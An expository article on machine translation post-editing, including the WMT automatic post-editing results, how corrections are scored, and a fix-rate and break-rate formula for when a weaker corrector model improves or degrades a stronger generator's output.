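# When a weaker model should correct a stronger one: the evidence from machine translation post-editing

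## What post-editing is, and what changes when the corrector is the weaker party

Post-editing is the correction of a machine translation by a person or another program. The post-editor compares the translation with the source text, repairs the errors and keeps the rest. Researchers discussed the practice as early as 1951, and translation agencies now sell it as a service with its own international standard. It probably provides the longest record of one party correcting machine-generated text, which makes it useful to people who build AI systems in which one language model corrects another. For most of that record, the corrector was more skilled than the translation system. In many language pairs this is no longer true, and it is often untrue when a small model checks a large one.

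Chatterjee's doctoral thesis, *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019), gives a short example. The English source is "All values, even primitive values, are objects." The translation system produced *alle Werte, auch Grundwerte, handelt es sich um Objekte*. A German reader can guess the meaning, but the sentence is ungrammatical because *handelt es sich um* ("it is a matter of") needs the preposition *bei* and the dative case, and both are missing. The human version is *Bei allen Werten, auch Grundwerten, handelt es sich um Objekte*. It adds one word, changes three endings and leaves the rest alone.

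### Light, full and automatic post-editing

How much a post-editor should change depends on what the text is for. The trade's standard, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2017), defines two levels of post-editing by their result. Light post-editing aims for a "merely comprehensible" text, and full post-editing for one comparable to a human translation. Under the industry guidelines reprinted in *How to deal with errors in machine translation* (O'Brien, 2022), editors at both levels should use as much of the raw output as possible, and light editors need not correct style.

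Light and full post-editing are hard to separate in practice. O'Brien gives a sentence in which teachers "could be training" (for "trained") to teach languages in "early learn settings" (for "learning"). Both errors take seconds to fix, which sounds like light editing, but the light guidelines would probably let them stand and the full guidelines require fixing them. Rico Pérez (2024), in *Re-thinking Machine Translation Post-Editing Guidelines*, reports that working translators struggle to separate essential changes from preferential ones. Telling a model to "fix only the errors" raises the same problem, because the editor must be able to tell an error from a matter of taste, and a weak editor is the least likely to manage it.

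In automatic post-editing (APE), a program corrects the translation instead of a person. Knight and Chander proposed an early version in *Automated Postediting of Documents* (1994). Their "detachable" post-editor was a separate module that needed no access to a translation system's internals and could therefore serve several systems at once. They proposed two types. An adaptive post-editor would learn to imitate the recurring repairs a person made to one system's output, and a general one would handle a single kind of error wherever it occurred.

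They built one of the general type, for English articles. Japanese has no articles, so translations from Japanese often lacked them. Their program learned from over 400,000 noun phrases in the *Wall Street Journal*. To test it, they blanked out each article in newspaper text and had the program choose between *the* and *a/an*. It restored the original article 78% of the time, while always guessing *the* would have scored 67%. People who saw only the noun phrase and four neighbouring words scored 83% to 88%, and people who saw the whole text scored about 95%.

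Every article slot in the test was blank when the program reached it, so the program could not replace a correct article with a wrong one. If the same program overwrote the articles of a system that already gets 95% of them right, the text would get worse, even though the program would be as accurate as before.

Chatterjee explains why the detachable design lasted. A small agency that buys translations from Google or Bing cannot retrain the engine, the engine repeats its mistakes, and each human correction leaves behind a training example for a program that could make the same repair. APE's gains shrank as translation systems improved, however, and Lavie (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, reports that minimal editing remains hard even with quality indicators to guide it. (WMT is the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose competitions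 supply much of the evidence in this field.)

### How researchers score a correction

Translation edit rate (TER) is the number of edits that turn a text into a reference text, divided by the length of the reference:

TER = edits ÷ words in the reference

An edit inserts, deletes or substitutes a word, or moves a block of words. Fewer edits are better. Chatterjee's example includes a third German version, from an automatic post-editor. The counts below use the human version as the reference and ignore punctuation.

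| Version | German text | Edits | TER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | alle Werte, auch Grundwerte, handelt es sich um Objekte | 4 | 0.4 |
| Automatic post-edit | Alle Werte, auch Grundwerte, sind Objekte | 8 | 0.8 |
| Human version | Bei allen Werten, auch Grundwerten, handelt es sich um Objekte | 0 | 0 |

Chatterjee presents the automatic post-edit as a case of over-correction, meaning a change to what was already acceptable, and its edit rate is twice that of the machine translation it replaced. But the post-edit is grammatical German with the right meaning, and the machine translation was not grammatical. Edit rate measures the distance from one person's wording, so when it rises after a correction, the corrector may have made the translation worse or may only have phrased it differently.

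Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) avoids this by asking people about errors directly. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how professional translators mark each error and assign it a category and a severity, and how a formula then adds up the weights. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) gives a minor error a weight of 1, a major one 5 and a critical one 10. An annotator who judged the missing *bei* construction to be one major error would add five points to the machine translation's error score for it, and none to the automatic post-edit's. A lighter variant, Error Span Annotation (ESA), has annotators mark errors as minor or major and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100.

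Human annotation is slow, so most experiments also use learned scores. The best known come from the COMET family of neural networks, which are trained on human ratings and score a translation using the source and usually a reference translation. Some versions, such as CometKiwi, don't need a reference. These scores are better at comparing systems than at judging a single text. Kanojia and colleagues checked three reference-free scores, two of them from the COMET family, against human judgments. For two translations of the same passage, each score matched the human preference only 56% to 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. An average over thousands of passages can still be informative, but a COMET gain on one output is very weak evidence that a correction helped.

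### The reversal

The first translation machines were so poor that almost any literate person could improve on their output. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on post-editing, Nunes Vieira, Alonso and Bywood trace the post-editor's role to a 1951 paper by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who wrote of a machine with a "human partner". Some early writers did not expect this partner to know the source language. Over the following decades post-editing became a professional role, and by 2017 the ISO standard for post-editing required formal training or experience. The standard's introduction explains that no machine translation system produces output equal to a human translation, so the final quality depends on the human. ISO has since listed the standard for revision.

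That premise has not held up well. WMT's organisers have annotators score the human reference translation in the same way as the machine entries, and *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collects the results of the MQM campaigns. In 2022 and 2023, the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, it ranked first in none of three. It came second of 15 from Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 from English to Spanish, and the two English-to-German references came sixth and ninth of 19. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues chose harder test texts, but human references still reached the winning cluster (the top entries that cannot be separated statistically) in only six of 15 pairs.

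The references in these rankings vary in quality, because each is the work of whichever translator the organisers hired. In 2023, when references won everywhere else, the Chinese-English one came twelfth of 16, probably more because that reference was weak than because the machines were strong. Kocmi and colleagues also suspect that error counts overrate translations that are technically clean but miss an author's voice. The rankings therefore show that a competent professional, hired in the ordinary way, now often produces a worse translation than the system whose output they might be asked to correct, but not that machines translate better than the best humans. The errors that remain in such output are also harder to notice, because the text around them reads well.

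For its 2026 competition, WMT encouraged translators to post-edit machine output when making the references, and planned to have no human reference for many language pairs (WMT, 2026). Kanojia and colleagues had to build substitute references for ten of these pairs from machine translations. Machine translation is now judged partly against corrected machine text, so it matters more whether the corrections improved that text.

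### Where correctors sit in alignment pipelines

Alignment means making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and much of this work consists of passing one model's output through another. The *generator* is the model whose output needs correcting, and a *corrector* is any person or model that acts on that output to improve it. There are several kinds of corrector, and translation has a working example of each.

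An *editor* changes the text itself. A developer might place one between a chatbot and its users to rewrite each response, removing false claims or dangerous instructions. This is the detachable post-editor of 1994 in a new setting. It carries the most direct risk because users receive whatever the editor writes.

A *critic* comments on a draft and leaves the rewriting to another model, often the generator. The reviser can, in principle, ignore a bad comment. One model can also both criticize and revise. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, prompts models of under 30 billion parameters (small by current standards) to return a quality score, MQM error marks, suggested fixes and a full post-edit in a single pass. The models' scores rank translation systems much as human judges do, but this doesn't show whether their edits are good.

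A *selector* picks one of several drafts and writes nothing itself. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, generate a pool of translations for each passage, have language models compare them in pairs, and keep the one with the most wins. A selector cannot introduce an error of its own, but it can discard the better draft, as happened to Kanojia and colleagues. Their selector relied mainly on a learned score and chose among translations by seven models. Human judges scored the result within two ESA points of the strongest competing systems when it kept a translation from one of the two frontier models, but 14 to 17 points below them when it kept one from an open model specialised in translation. The frontier models had translated those documents too, so the loss came from the selector's choice.

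Correctors also repair the examples that a model will be trained on. The editing is the same as in a deployed system, but no user sees the individual repairs, and the new model can learn a mistake that recurs across the data.

In all of these places the corrector is often less capable than the generator, partly because running a second large model on every response doubles the cost. Some developers may also prefer an older, smaller model because they have had longer to test it. And a laboratory has no stronger model to check its strongest one.

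### What "weaker" means

A corrector is weaker than a generator if it does the generator's task worse when each works alone. The *capability gap* is the difference between their scores when both get the same inputs, neither sees the other's answers, and both are scored the same way. This gap does not directly measure skill at correction, which is a different task because the corrector starts with a draft. Spotting a wrong number in a translation, for example, can be much easier than producing the translation.

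A corrector can add something even when it is much weaker than the translator. Knight and Chander's program could not translate a word of Japanese. Kanojia and colleagues ran a simple language identifier over 3,277 translations that an early version of their selector had picked. It flagged 154 as being in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. The selector's learned scores had not ruled out any of them. When the team penalised candidates that the identifier flagged, the count fell to zero. However, nine of the 154 were correct Indonesian that the identifier mistook for Malay, so the penalty also counted against good Indonesian translations.

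The value of correction depends on how the two parties' errors overlap, which can't be inferred from the gap in their accuracy alone. Suppose a generator answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a corrector, working alone, answers 75 correctly, a gap of 15 points. Suppose the corrector's 75 include six of the ten questions that the generator got wrong. Only the corrector is right on those six, and only the generator is right on 21 others. If the corrector replaced every answer with its own, it would gain the six and lose the 21. If it could identify the six and changed only those, it would raise the generator's score from 90 to 96.

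## Calculating when correction gains more than it costs

Whether a correction step helps depends on three numbers. The generator's *accuracy*, *a*, is the share of its outputs that are right. The *fix rate*, *c*, is the chance that the corrector turns a wrong output into a right one, and the *break rate*, *b*, is the chance that it turns a right output into a wrong one. In the example of 100 questions above, a corrector that overwrites every answer fixes six of the ten wrong ones and breaks 21 of the 90 right ones, so *c* is 0.60 and *b* is about 0.23.

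### The break-even rule

Wrong outputs make up a share 1 − a of the total. The corrector fixes a fraction c of them, which adds (1 − a)c to accuracy. It also breaks a fraction b of the right outputs, which takes away ab. One pass therefore changes accuracy by

change = (1 − a)c − ab

The change is positive when c is greater than a(b + c), so correction helps only while

a < c ÷ (b + c)

If a corrector fixes 40% of wrong outputs and breaks 5% of right ones, its break-even point is an accuracy before correction of 0.40 ÷ 0.45, or about 88.9%.

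| Generator's accuracy | Fixed, per 1,000 outputs | Broken, per 1,000 outputs | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 of 300 | 35 of 700 | +8.5 points |
| 90% | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | −0.5 points |
| 95% | 20 of 50 | 47.5 of 950 | −2.75 points |

The corrector is the same in every row, and only the generator has improved. A team that upgrades its generator from 70% to 95% accuracy and keeps the corrector will see final accuracy rise from 78.5% to 92.25%. Unless the team also scores the uncorrected outputs, it can easily miss that the corrector now lowers accuracy by 2.75 percentage points.

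Equivalently, c ÷ b must exceed a ÷ (1 − a). At 75% accuracy, the corrector must fix errors at more than three times the rate at which it breaks right outputs. At 95% the threshold is 19 times, and at 99% it is 99 times. Reitich (2026) derives the same rule in *Correction and Corruption* and points out that a corrector that breaks more than one in 19 right outputs will lower the accuracy of a generator that is 95% accurate, even if it fixes every error.

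The capability gap appears nowhere in the formula. It matters only through its effect on b and c.

### Published fix and break rates

Most published measurements come from self-correction, where a model revises its own answer, but the arithmetic is the same as with two models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, were early to split the effect into keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones, and they measured both for 11 models. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, did the same for 29 open-weight models. The table gives a few of their results and two of Reitich's that involve a pair of models. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems. The break-even column is calculated from the two rates.

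| Model and task | Accuracy before | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ (Zhang) | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | 88.2% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ (Zhang) | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K (Yang and colleagues) | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K (Yang and colleagues) | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84.4% | 78.1% |
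| Llama 3.2 shown Mistral's solution, arithmetic (Reitich) | 83.8% | 39.5% | 27.2% | 59.2% | 67.4% |
| Mistral shown Llama 3.2's solution, arithmetic (Reitich) | 34.6% | 80.4% | 5.8% | 93.3% | 85.2% |

Llama-3.1-70B comes close to the worked example. It fixed 122 of its 349 wrong answers and broke 159 of its 2,921 right ones, a net loss of 37. OLMo fixed a smaller share of its errors but still gained, because it broke only 40 of its 2,807 right answers. In the GSM8K rows, Llama3-8B broke right answers more than twice as often as GPT-4 Turbo did, but it started from 71% accuracy, so it had far more errors to fix.

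Reitich's pair is the closest of these to a weak model correcting a strong one. Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solved them again when shown a worked solution from the much weaker Mistral. The second time, it corrected 32 of its wrong answers and changed 114 right answers to wrong ones. But nobody asked Llama 3.2 to check Mistral's work, so the experiment is probably better evidence of the danger of showing a model bad help than of how a deliberately designed correction system would perform.

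The trade-off also applies to newer models. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview revised its answers to hard multiple-choice reasoning problems, 84% of which it had initially answered correctly. The revisions fixed about a quarter of the wrong answers and broke about 3.5% of the right ones. At those rates, break-even is at an initial accuracy near 88%, so revision still raised accuracy by one percentage point.

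The wording of the instruction can greatly change both the share of errors a model fixes and the share of right answers it breaks. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama3-8B the same question again, it fixed 29% of its errors and broke 9% of its right answers, averaged over three benchmarks. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered these rates to 15% and 4%, and a prompt to look for errors raised them to 49% and 32%. These averages put the break-even points at roughly 76%, 79% and 60%, so the prompt that fixed the most errors would be the worst choice for a good generator. Zhang compared five instructions on BoolQ across 11 models and found that all five lowered average accuracy, though a neutral request to double-check lowered it least.

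### What repeated passes do

Many pipelines run the corrector more than once. If the two rates stay the same, accuracy after the next pass is

next a = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

A pass leaves accuracy unchanged when a is c ÷ (b + c), which is the break-even point. Each pass multiplies the distance from that point by 1 − b − c, which is 0.55 for the example corrector, so accuracy approaches 88.9% from either side. Starting from 70%, it rises to 78.5%, 83.2% and 85.7% over three passes. Starting from 95%, it falls to 92.25%, about 90.7% and 89.9%.

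With repeated correction, the quality of the first draft affects accuracy along the way, but the final level depends only on the corrector. At 88.9%, each pass over 1,000 outputs fixes about 44 of the 111 wrong ones and breaks about 44 of the 889 right ones, so accuracy stops changing. Repeated correction can therefore raise a poor generator's accuracy to 88.9% at most, and it lowers the accuracy of a generator that starts above that level.

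In an extreme case, the corrector ignores the draft and answers from scratch, so its chance *s* of being right is the same whether or not the draft was right. Then c is s, b is 1 − s, and the system's accuracy after one pass equals the corrector's own. A corrector can have a ceiling well above its own accuracy, but only if it leaves most correct drafts unchanged.

A year later, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They gave Llama3-8B sets of starting answers of which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were right, and after repeated revision accuracy converged to the same level from every start. They also used rates from a single round to predict the accuracy of several models over five rounds, and the predicted curves fitted well. Each model revised its own answers when asked the question again, so the experiments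 support the arithmetic but don't measure how a weaker corrector behaves. In translation, *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) varied the drafting model and the reviser separately and found a ceiling that depended on the reviser's strength.

If b is zero, the ceiling is 100% and the only loss is the time taken to reach it. Yang's group produced this case artificially by stopping the revision of each question as soon as the answer was right, which requires knowing the right answer. For code, software tests can sometimes identify a correct answer. Without a rule for stopping, a system may replace correct answers with wrong ones. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) reports that in a code repair experiment with forced revisions, 82.0% of attempts were correct after the first revision and 69.3% after the third, although 85.3% had been correct at some point.

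### When a fix and a break have different stakes

Accuracy counts every error equally, and a developer may not want to. Let a fix be worth G and let a break cost L. One pass then changes the expected value of an output by (1 − a)cG − abL, and correction is worthwhile while

a < cG ÷ (cG + bL)

Zhang gives a similar formula that also includes the cost of the extra model call, but tests only the case where fixing an error and introducing one count equally and the call costs nothing.

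Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions about medicines and gets 9,500 right. Of the 500 wrong answers, 480 contain minor slips that cause one unit of harm each, and 20 give dangerous doses that cause 100 units each. The corrector from the worked example fixes 40% of both kinds, so it removes 192 minor slips and eight dangerous doses and prevents 992 units of harm. It also breaks 475 right answers, for example by dropping a useful detail, which causes one unit of harm each. Accuracy falls from 95% to 92.25%, but the corrector prevents 517 more units of harm than it causes. The average fix prevents about five times as much harm as a break causes, so the break-even accuracy rises from 88.9% to about 97.5%.

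The result depends heavily on the breaks staying minor. If six of the 475 introduced a dangerous dose, they would add 594 units of harm and eliminate the gain. That is about one in 1,600 of the 9,500 right answers, a rate a developer would not notice in a test of a few hundred. A safer design would let the corrector withhold an answer but not write a new dose, so that it could not introduce a dangerous one.

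A break can also do more harm than a fix does good. If it does five times as much, the same corrector has a break-even accuracy of about 62%. Correction then helps only when the generator is less accurate than that, and few generators in use today are.

### When the assumptions fail

The worked example keeps b and c constant while the generator improves, but the fix rate, at least, probably falls, because a better generator no longer makes the easy mistakes. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked models to correct their own errors on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 had solved 66% of the problems and fixed 26.8% of its errors. DeepSeek had solved 94% and fixed 16.7%. When the models classified their own errors, most of GPT-3.5's were calculation slips, while most of DeepSeek's were mistakes in reasoning or in understanding the problem.

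This evidence is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed five, so its true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%. The corrector also changed along with the generator. But if Li is right, the worked example overstates how well the corrector performs. With c at 0.25 instead of 0.40, the loss at 95% accuracy would be 3.5 points.

Both rates also depend on the task. Stav and colleagues found that models broke at most 2.1% of all answers when the task was to find values that satisfy a logical formula, where checking an answer is easy, but up to 13.25% on reasoning and expert-knowledge questions. A forecast based on these rates can therefore become less accurate when the mix of tasks changes. Reitich measured the rates on two batches of arithmetic problems and used them to predict accuracy on a third. The forecasts missed by an average of 0.8 points when the mix of difficulty was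 the same, and by 7.1 points when the test problems all had one level of difficulty. Measuring the rates separately for each level reduced the 7.1-point error to 3.8 points.

The rates can also change from pass to pass. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) follows models that repair configuration code over several rounds and counts regressions, which are security checks that passed before a repair and failed after it. The regression rate was 22.8% at the first repair, peaked at 29.5% at the third and fell to 20.8% at the fifth. A forecast based only on the first round would have underestimated the regression rate in the next two.

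The assumption that an output is either right or wrong fits translation poorly, because one edit can improve a passage's style and damage its meaning. When Tan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 revise its own literary translations, the overall quality score rose by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale while the accuracy component fell by 0.2. Whether that counts as a fix depends on the threshold the designer chooses. For graded outputs, it is better to replace the two rates with the average gain on outputs that improve and the average loss on those that get worse, each multiplied by how often it occurs.

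The repeated-pass result also assumes that a corrector that failed to fix an error has the same chance of fixing it on the next pass. This is often false. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* studied models repairing their own programs and found that 53% of the total improvement came at the first attempt. Of the programs that never recovered, between 38% and 49% came back with the same wrong code ten times in a row. The first pass removes the errors that the corrector can fix, so c is lower for those that remain. The break rate, b, may also drop, since a correct answer that has survived one revision is more likely to survive another. Later passes then change less, and accuracy can settle well above or below c ÷ (b + c). The one-pass rule is unaffected because it only counts what changed.

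### Estimating the two rates

To measure b and c, a developer runs the corrector on a sample of the generator's outputs and labels every output before and after, using the same criterion both times. Each item falls into one of four groups: right and still right, right and now wrong, wrong and now right, or wrong and still wrong. Then

c = wrong-to-right ÷ all initially wrong

b = right-to-wrong ÷ all initially right

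Accuracy before and after correction is not enough to work out how many errors were fixed and how many right answers were broken. Reitich reanalyses an earlier result in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 maths problems and went from 191 right to 183, a net loss of eight. The model could have fixed none of its nine errors and broken eight right answers, or fixed all nine and broken 17, so its fix rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

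Estimating the break rate, b, requires a large number of right outputs for two reasons. Breaks are usually rare, so a modest sample contains only a handful. The formula also multiplies b by the generator's accuracy, a, which is high for any generator worth deploying. At 95% accuracy, an error of one point in b shifts the forecast by 0.95 points, while an error of one point in c shifts it by only 0.05.

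Suppose a test on 100 right outputs finds five breaks. The 95% confidence interval for the break rate b runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. With c at 0.40, the break-even accuracy could be anywhere from 78% to 96%, so the test hardly narrows the decision. With 100 breaks in 2,000 right outputs, b lies between about 4.1% and 6.1%, and break-even accuracy between 87% and 91%. In Zhang's data, the interval was also narrower for the model with more right answers. One model's break rate had an interval of 14.2% to 24.3% on 230 right answers, and another's had an interval of 3.0% to 5.5% on 1,049.

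A corrector that leaves 100 right outputs intact could still have a break rate, b, of about 3%. If the generator is 99% accurate and the corrector fixes 40% of errors, correction improves overall accuracy only when b is below about 0.4%. Establishing that takes roughly 750 right outputs without a single break. Reitich adds half a break to the count and one to the number of right outputs, which at least keeps a small test from returning an estimate of exactly zero.

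A generator that is right 95% of the time produces only about 50 wrong outputs in 1,000. Because c is measured only on wrong outputs, a developer can collect extra errors and measure it separately, as long as they are this generator's own errors, not ones planted by hand. The right outputs should likewise come from the traffic the system will handle, and the corrector should run with its final prompt and settings, because changing the prompt changes both rates.

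When a corrector is close to break-even, even a large test may not show whether it helps or hurts. In the worked example at 90% accuracy, correction lowers accuracy by half a point, and distinguishing that loss from no change would take about 13,000 labelled outputs. A test that large is rarely worth running, because a corrector so close to break-even adds the cost of another model call for almost no benefit. The developer can leave the corrector out or look for a way to apply it only to the outputs most likely to be wrong.

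## Comparing a corrector with leaving the output alone

A correction step has to beat leaving every output as it is. The score of the unchanged output is called the *do-nothing baseline*, and a corrector's own score means little without it. In a 2019 competition, the best program for correcting English-German translations lowered their edit rate (TER) from 16.84 to 16.06 edits per 100 words. The best program for English-Russian reached a similar rate, 16.59, but its translations had started at 16.16, so it made them worse.

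The competition was one of the automatic post-editing tasks that WMT has run since 2015. These tasks cover three kinds of generator and always report this baseline, so their results show how the value of correction changed as translation improved.

### The WMT tasks from 2015 to 2024

The set-up barely changed over these years. The organisers translated a set of texts with a system unknown to the entrants, then had people post-edit the translations. Entrants received thousands of examples, each with a source sentence, its translation and the post-edited version. They trained a corrector on these and ran it on new translations from the same system. The main score was the TER between the corrector's text and the human post-edit. Because the post-editor started from the raw translation, a raw translation with a TER of zero is one the post-editor didn't change.

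*Findings of the Quality Estimation Shared Task at WMT 2024* (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2024) collects the results, in which a negative change is an improvement. Statistical systems, the older kind, assemble a translation from phrases found in bilingual texts, while neural systems generate it with a single trained network.

| Year | Language pair | Generator | TER before correction | Best entry's change in TER |
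|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | English-Spanish | Statistical | 23.84 | +0.31 |
| 2016 | English-German | Statistical | 24.76 | −3.24 |
| 2017 | English-German | Statistical | 24.48 | −4.88 |
| 2017 | German-English | Statistical | 15.55 | −0.26 |
| 2018 | English-German | Statistical | 24.24 | −6.24 |
| 2018 | English-German | Neural | 16.84 | −0.38 |
| 2019 | English-German | Neural | 16.84 | −0.78 |
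| 2019 | English-Russian | Neural | 16.16 | +0.43 |
| 2020 | English-German | Neural | 31.56 | −11.35 |
| 2020 | English-Chinese | Neural | 59.49 | −12.13 |
| 2021 | English-German | Neural | 18.05 | −0.77 |
| 2022 | English-Marathi | Neural | 20.28 | −3.49 |
| 2023 | English-Marathi | Neural | 26.60 | +1.13 |
| 2024 | English-Hindi | Neural | 46.36 | −19.29 |
| 2024 | English-Tamil | Neural | 24.71 | −0.47 |

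The best gain from correcting statistical translations grew from nothing in 2015 to 6.24 points in 2018, as entrants moved to neural correctors. In 2018 the organisers also had the same teams correct neural translations from the same field, information technology. *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Negri and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best gain there was only 0.38 points.

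The type of generator was probably not the main reason. In 2017, correctors had gained even less on German-English medical texts, which a statistical system had already translated well. In 2020, the organisers translated Wikipedia articles with neural systems that had not been adapted to such text. The translations were much worse, and the best entries improved them by more than 11 points. *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Freitag and colleagues, 2020) reports that human judges' ratings of the best German corrections were statistically indistinguishable from their ratings of human post-edits.

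The same contrast appears within the 2024 results. The best Hindi entry changed 965 of 1,000 translations, making 756 better and 138 worse by TER. The best Tamil entry changed only 48, making 25 better and 18 worse, and its gain was not statistically significant. About half of the Tamil translations had needed almost no editing.

Zerva and colleagues report a correlation above 0.78 between the quality of the raw translations and the best gain, but it depends heavily on the three tasks with a raw TER above 30, which all had large gains. Among the other 12, the correlation is only about 0.33. Tasks with a raw TER between 23 and 27 ended anywhere from 6.24 points better to 1.13 points worse. So very poor translations were safe to correct, but for moderately good ones the starting score was a weak guide to whether correction would help.

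These tasks did not directly test weak correctors on strong generators. They did not measure how well each corrector could translate without a draft, and some correctors were built from strong translation systems. *HW-TSC's Participation at WMT 2020 Automatic Post Editing Shared Task* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a corrector that was first trained on WMT's news translation data and then given extra translations from outside systems. The correctors had also learned from thousands of human corrections of the generator's own output. A general-purpose model that checks a new generator has no such training, so these results may overstate how well it would do.

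### The 2025 correction task

Lavie reports the results of the 2025 round, the last before WMT replaced correction with a different task. For the first time, most of the translations came from large language models. The test set had 6,000 passages, 1,000 each for translation from English into Czech, Icelandic, Japanese, Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese. The organisers sampled across the range of quality, but most of the translations were good.

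Entrants also received quality annotations for each passage. One example in the WMT (2025) instructions is a line from a story, "Come on, Tenuk, you've shapeshifted into a Thraki before!", whose Icelandic translation had scored 41. The annotations marked the translation's opening words as a major error and the phrase about shapeshifting as a minor one. Entrants could use these annotations to decide what to fix, and were asked to make as few changes as possible.

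The main score was the change in CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. CometKiwi runs roughly from 0 to 1, and leaving the translation alone gives a change of zero. Three teams entered six systems. The organisers added two baselines, both using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. One edited the translation using automatic error marks, and the other ignored the translation and translated the source again.

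| System | Method | Average COMET change | Icelandic | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurreyPAI 1 | Retranslates with an open model chosen by quality score | +0.020 | +0.037 | +0.017 |
| Phrase 1 | OpenAI reasoning model, told to improve fluency in reasoned steps | +0.003 | +0.032 | −0.002 |
| Baseline, post-editing | Gemma with error marks | 0.000 | +0.007 | −0.001 |
| Baseline, retranslation | Gemma without the draft | 0.000 | +0.008 | −0.002 |
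| Pacifico | One model explains the errors, Gemini 1.5 Pro corrects them | −0.006 | +0.019 | −0.011 |
| Phrase 3 | OpenAI reasoning model, told only to correct errors | −0.006 | +0.027 | −0.013 |
| Phrase 2 | OpenAI reasoning model, told to improve fluency | −0.010 | +0.025 | −0.016 |
| SurreyPAI 2 | Blanks out marked errors and fills the gaps | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.011 |

Only two submissions beat the post-editing baseline, and only the winner improved the raw translations on average across the five languages other than Icelandic. The raw Icelandic translations were weaker, and seven of the eight systems improved them. The earlier tasks showed the same pattern, although they used different generators and a different scoring method.

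The Phrase entries used o3 and o3-mini, which were among the stronger reasoning models of the time, but two of the three entries lowered the average score. These correctors were probably more capable than many of the generators, because the organisers had slightly favoured small, open models when choosing which translations to include. If so, a corrector can be stronger than many of the generators and still lower the average on this metric. The team did not use the supplied error annotations, so its results do not show whether they would have helped.

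The winner, SurreyPAI 1, had the highest COMET change in 157 of 160 batches. Lavie made 60 of these by dividing up the test set and drew the other 100 at random. But all these comparisons used COMET, so any bias in the metric towards the winner's way of writing would affect every batch.

### Counting the changes as well as the gain

The 2025 task had a second score for how much a system rewrote to achieve its gain:

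gain-to-edit ratio = change in COMET ÷ TER between the original and the corrected text

In Icelandic, the winner, SurreyPAI 1, gained 0.037 with a gain-to-edit ratio of 0.027, and Phrase 3 gained 0.027 with a ratio of 0.063. Dividing each gain by its ratio gives the amount of editing, about 1.4 edits per word for SurreyPAI 1 and 0.4 for Phrase 3. Phrase 3 therefore got almost three-quarters of SurreyPAI 1's gain with less than a third of the editing. One would expect SurreyPAI 1's editing rate from a system that retranslates from scratch, and it fits badly with an instruction to change as little as possible.

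The amount of text a corrector changes matters when somebody has to check the result. A reviewer can inspect three changed words quickly but has to compare a rewritten passage with the source in full. If the generator's output has already passed other tests, a rewrite may also invalidate those results.

The ratio is misleading for correctors that make the output worse. SurreyPAI 2 lowered COMET by 0.011 and Pacifico by 0.006, yet their ratios were −0.007 and −0.033. Pacifico did about half as much damage, but its ratio was nearly five times worse because it made far fewer edits and so lost more per edit. A developer should use the ratio only to choose between correctors whose total gain is positive.

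### How the metric changes the result

Lavie also compared the corrected texts with human reference translations using two other metrics, BLEURT and chrF. BLEURT is a learned score of how similar two texts are in meaning. The chrF family counts the character sequences that two texts share, and the version used for languages other than Chinese and Japanese also counts shared words.

| System | COMET change | BLEURT change | chrF change |
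|---|---|---|---|
| SurreyPAI 1 | +0.020 | +0.010 | −0.577 |
| Phrase 1 | +0.003 | −0.011 | +1.066 |
| Baseline, post-editing | 0.000 | −0.004 | −0.348 |
| Baseline, retranslation | 0.000 | +0.003 | +3.670 |
| Pacifico | −0.006 | −0.024 | −1.374 |
| Phrase 3 | −0.006 | −0.118 | +1.226 |
| Phrase 2 | −0.010 | −0.116 | −0.184 |
| SurreyPAI 2 | −0.011 | −0.011 | −4.851 |

The metrics rank the options so differently that a team using only one could have defended almost any choice. The option ranked first by COMET is sixth by chrF, behind both baselines, and Phrase 3 is second by chrF but last by BLEURT.

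The values in the chrF column may be unreliable, however. The winner's average fell only because it lost 3.46 points in Czech. Its published change for the other five languages is exactly 0.000, which is hard to believe for a system that rewrote nearly everything. Some other values are extreme, such as Pacifico's loss of 42.9 points in Russian. The fall in the winner's average is therefore weak evidence that its translations moved away from the human ones.

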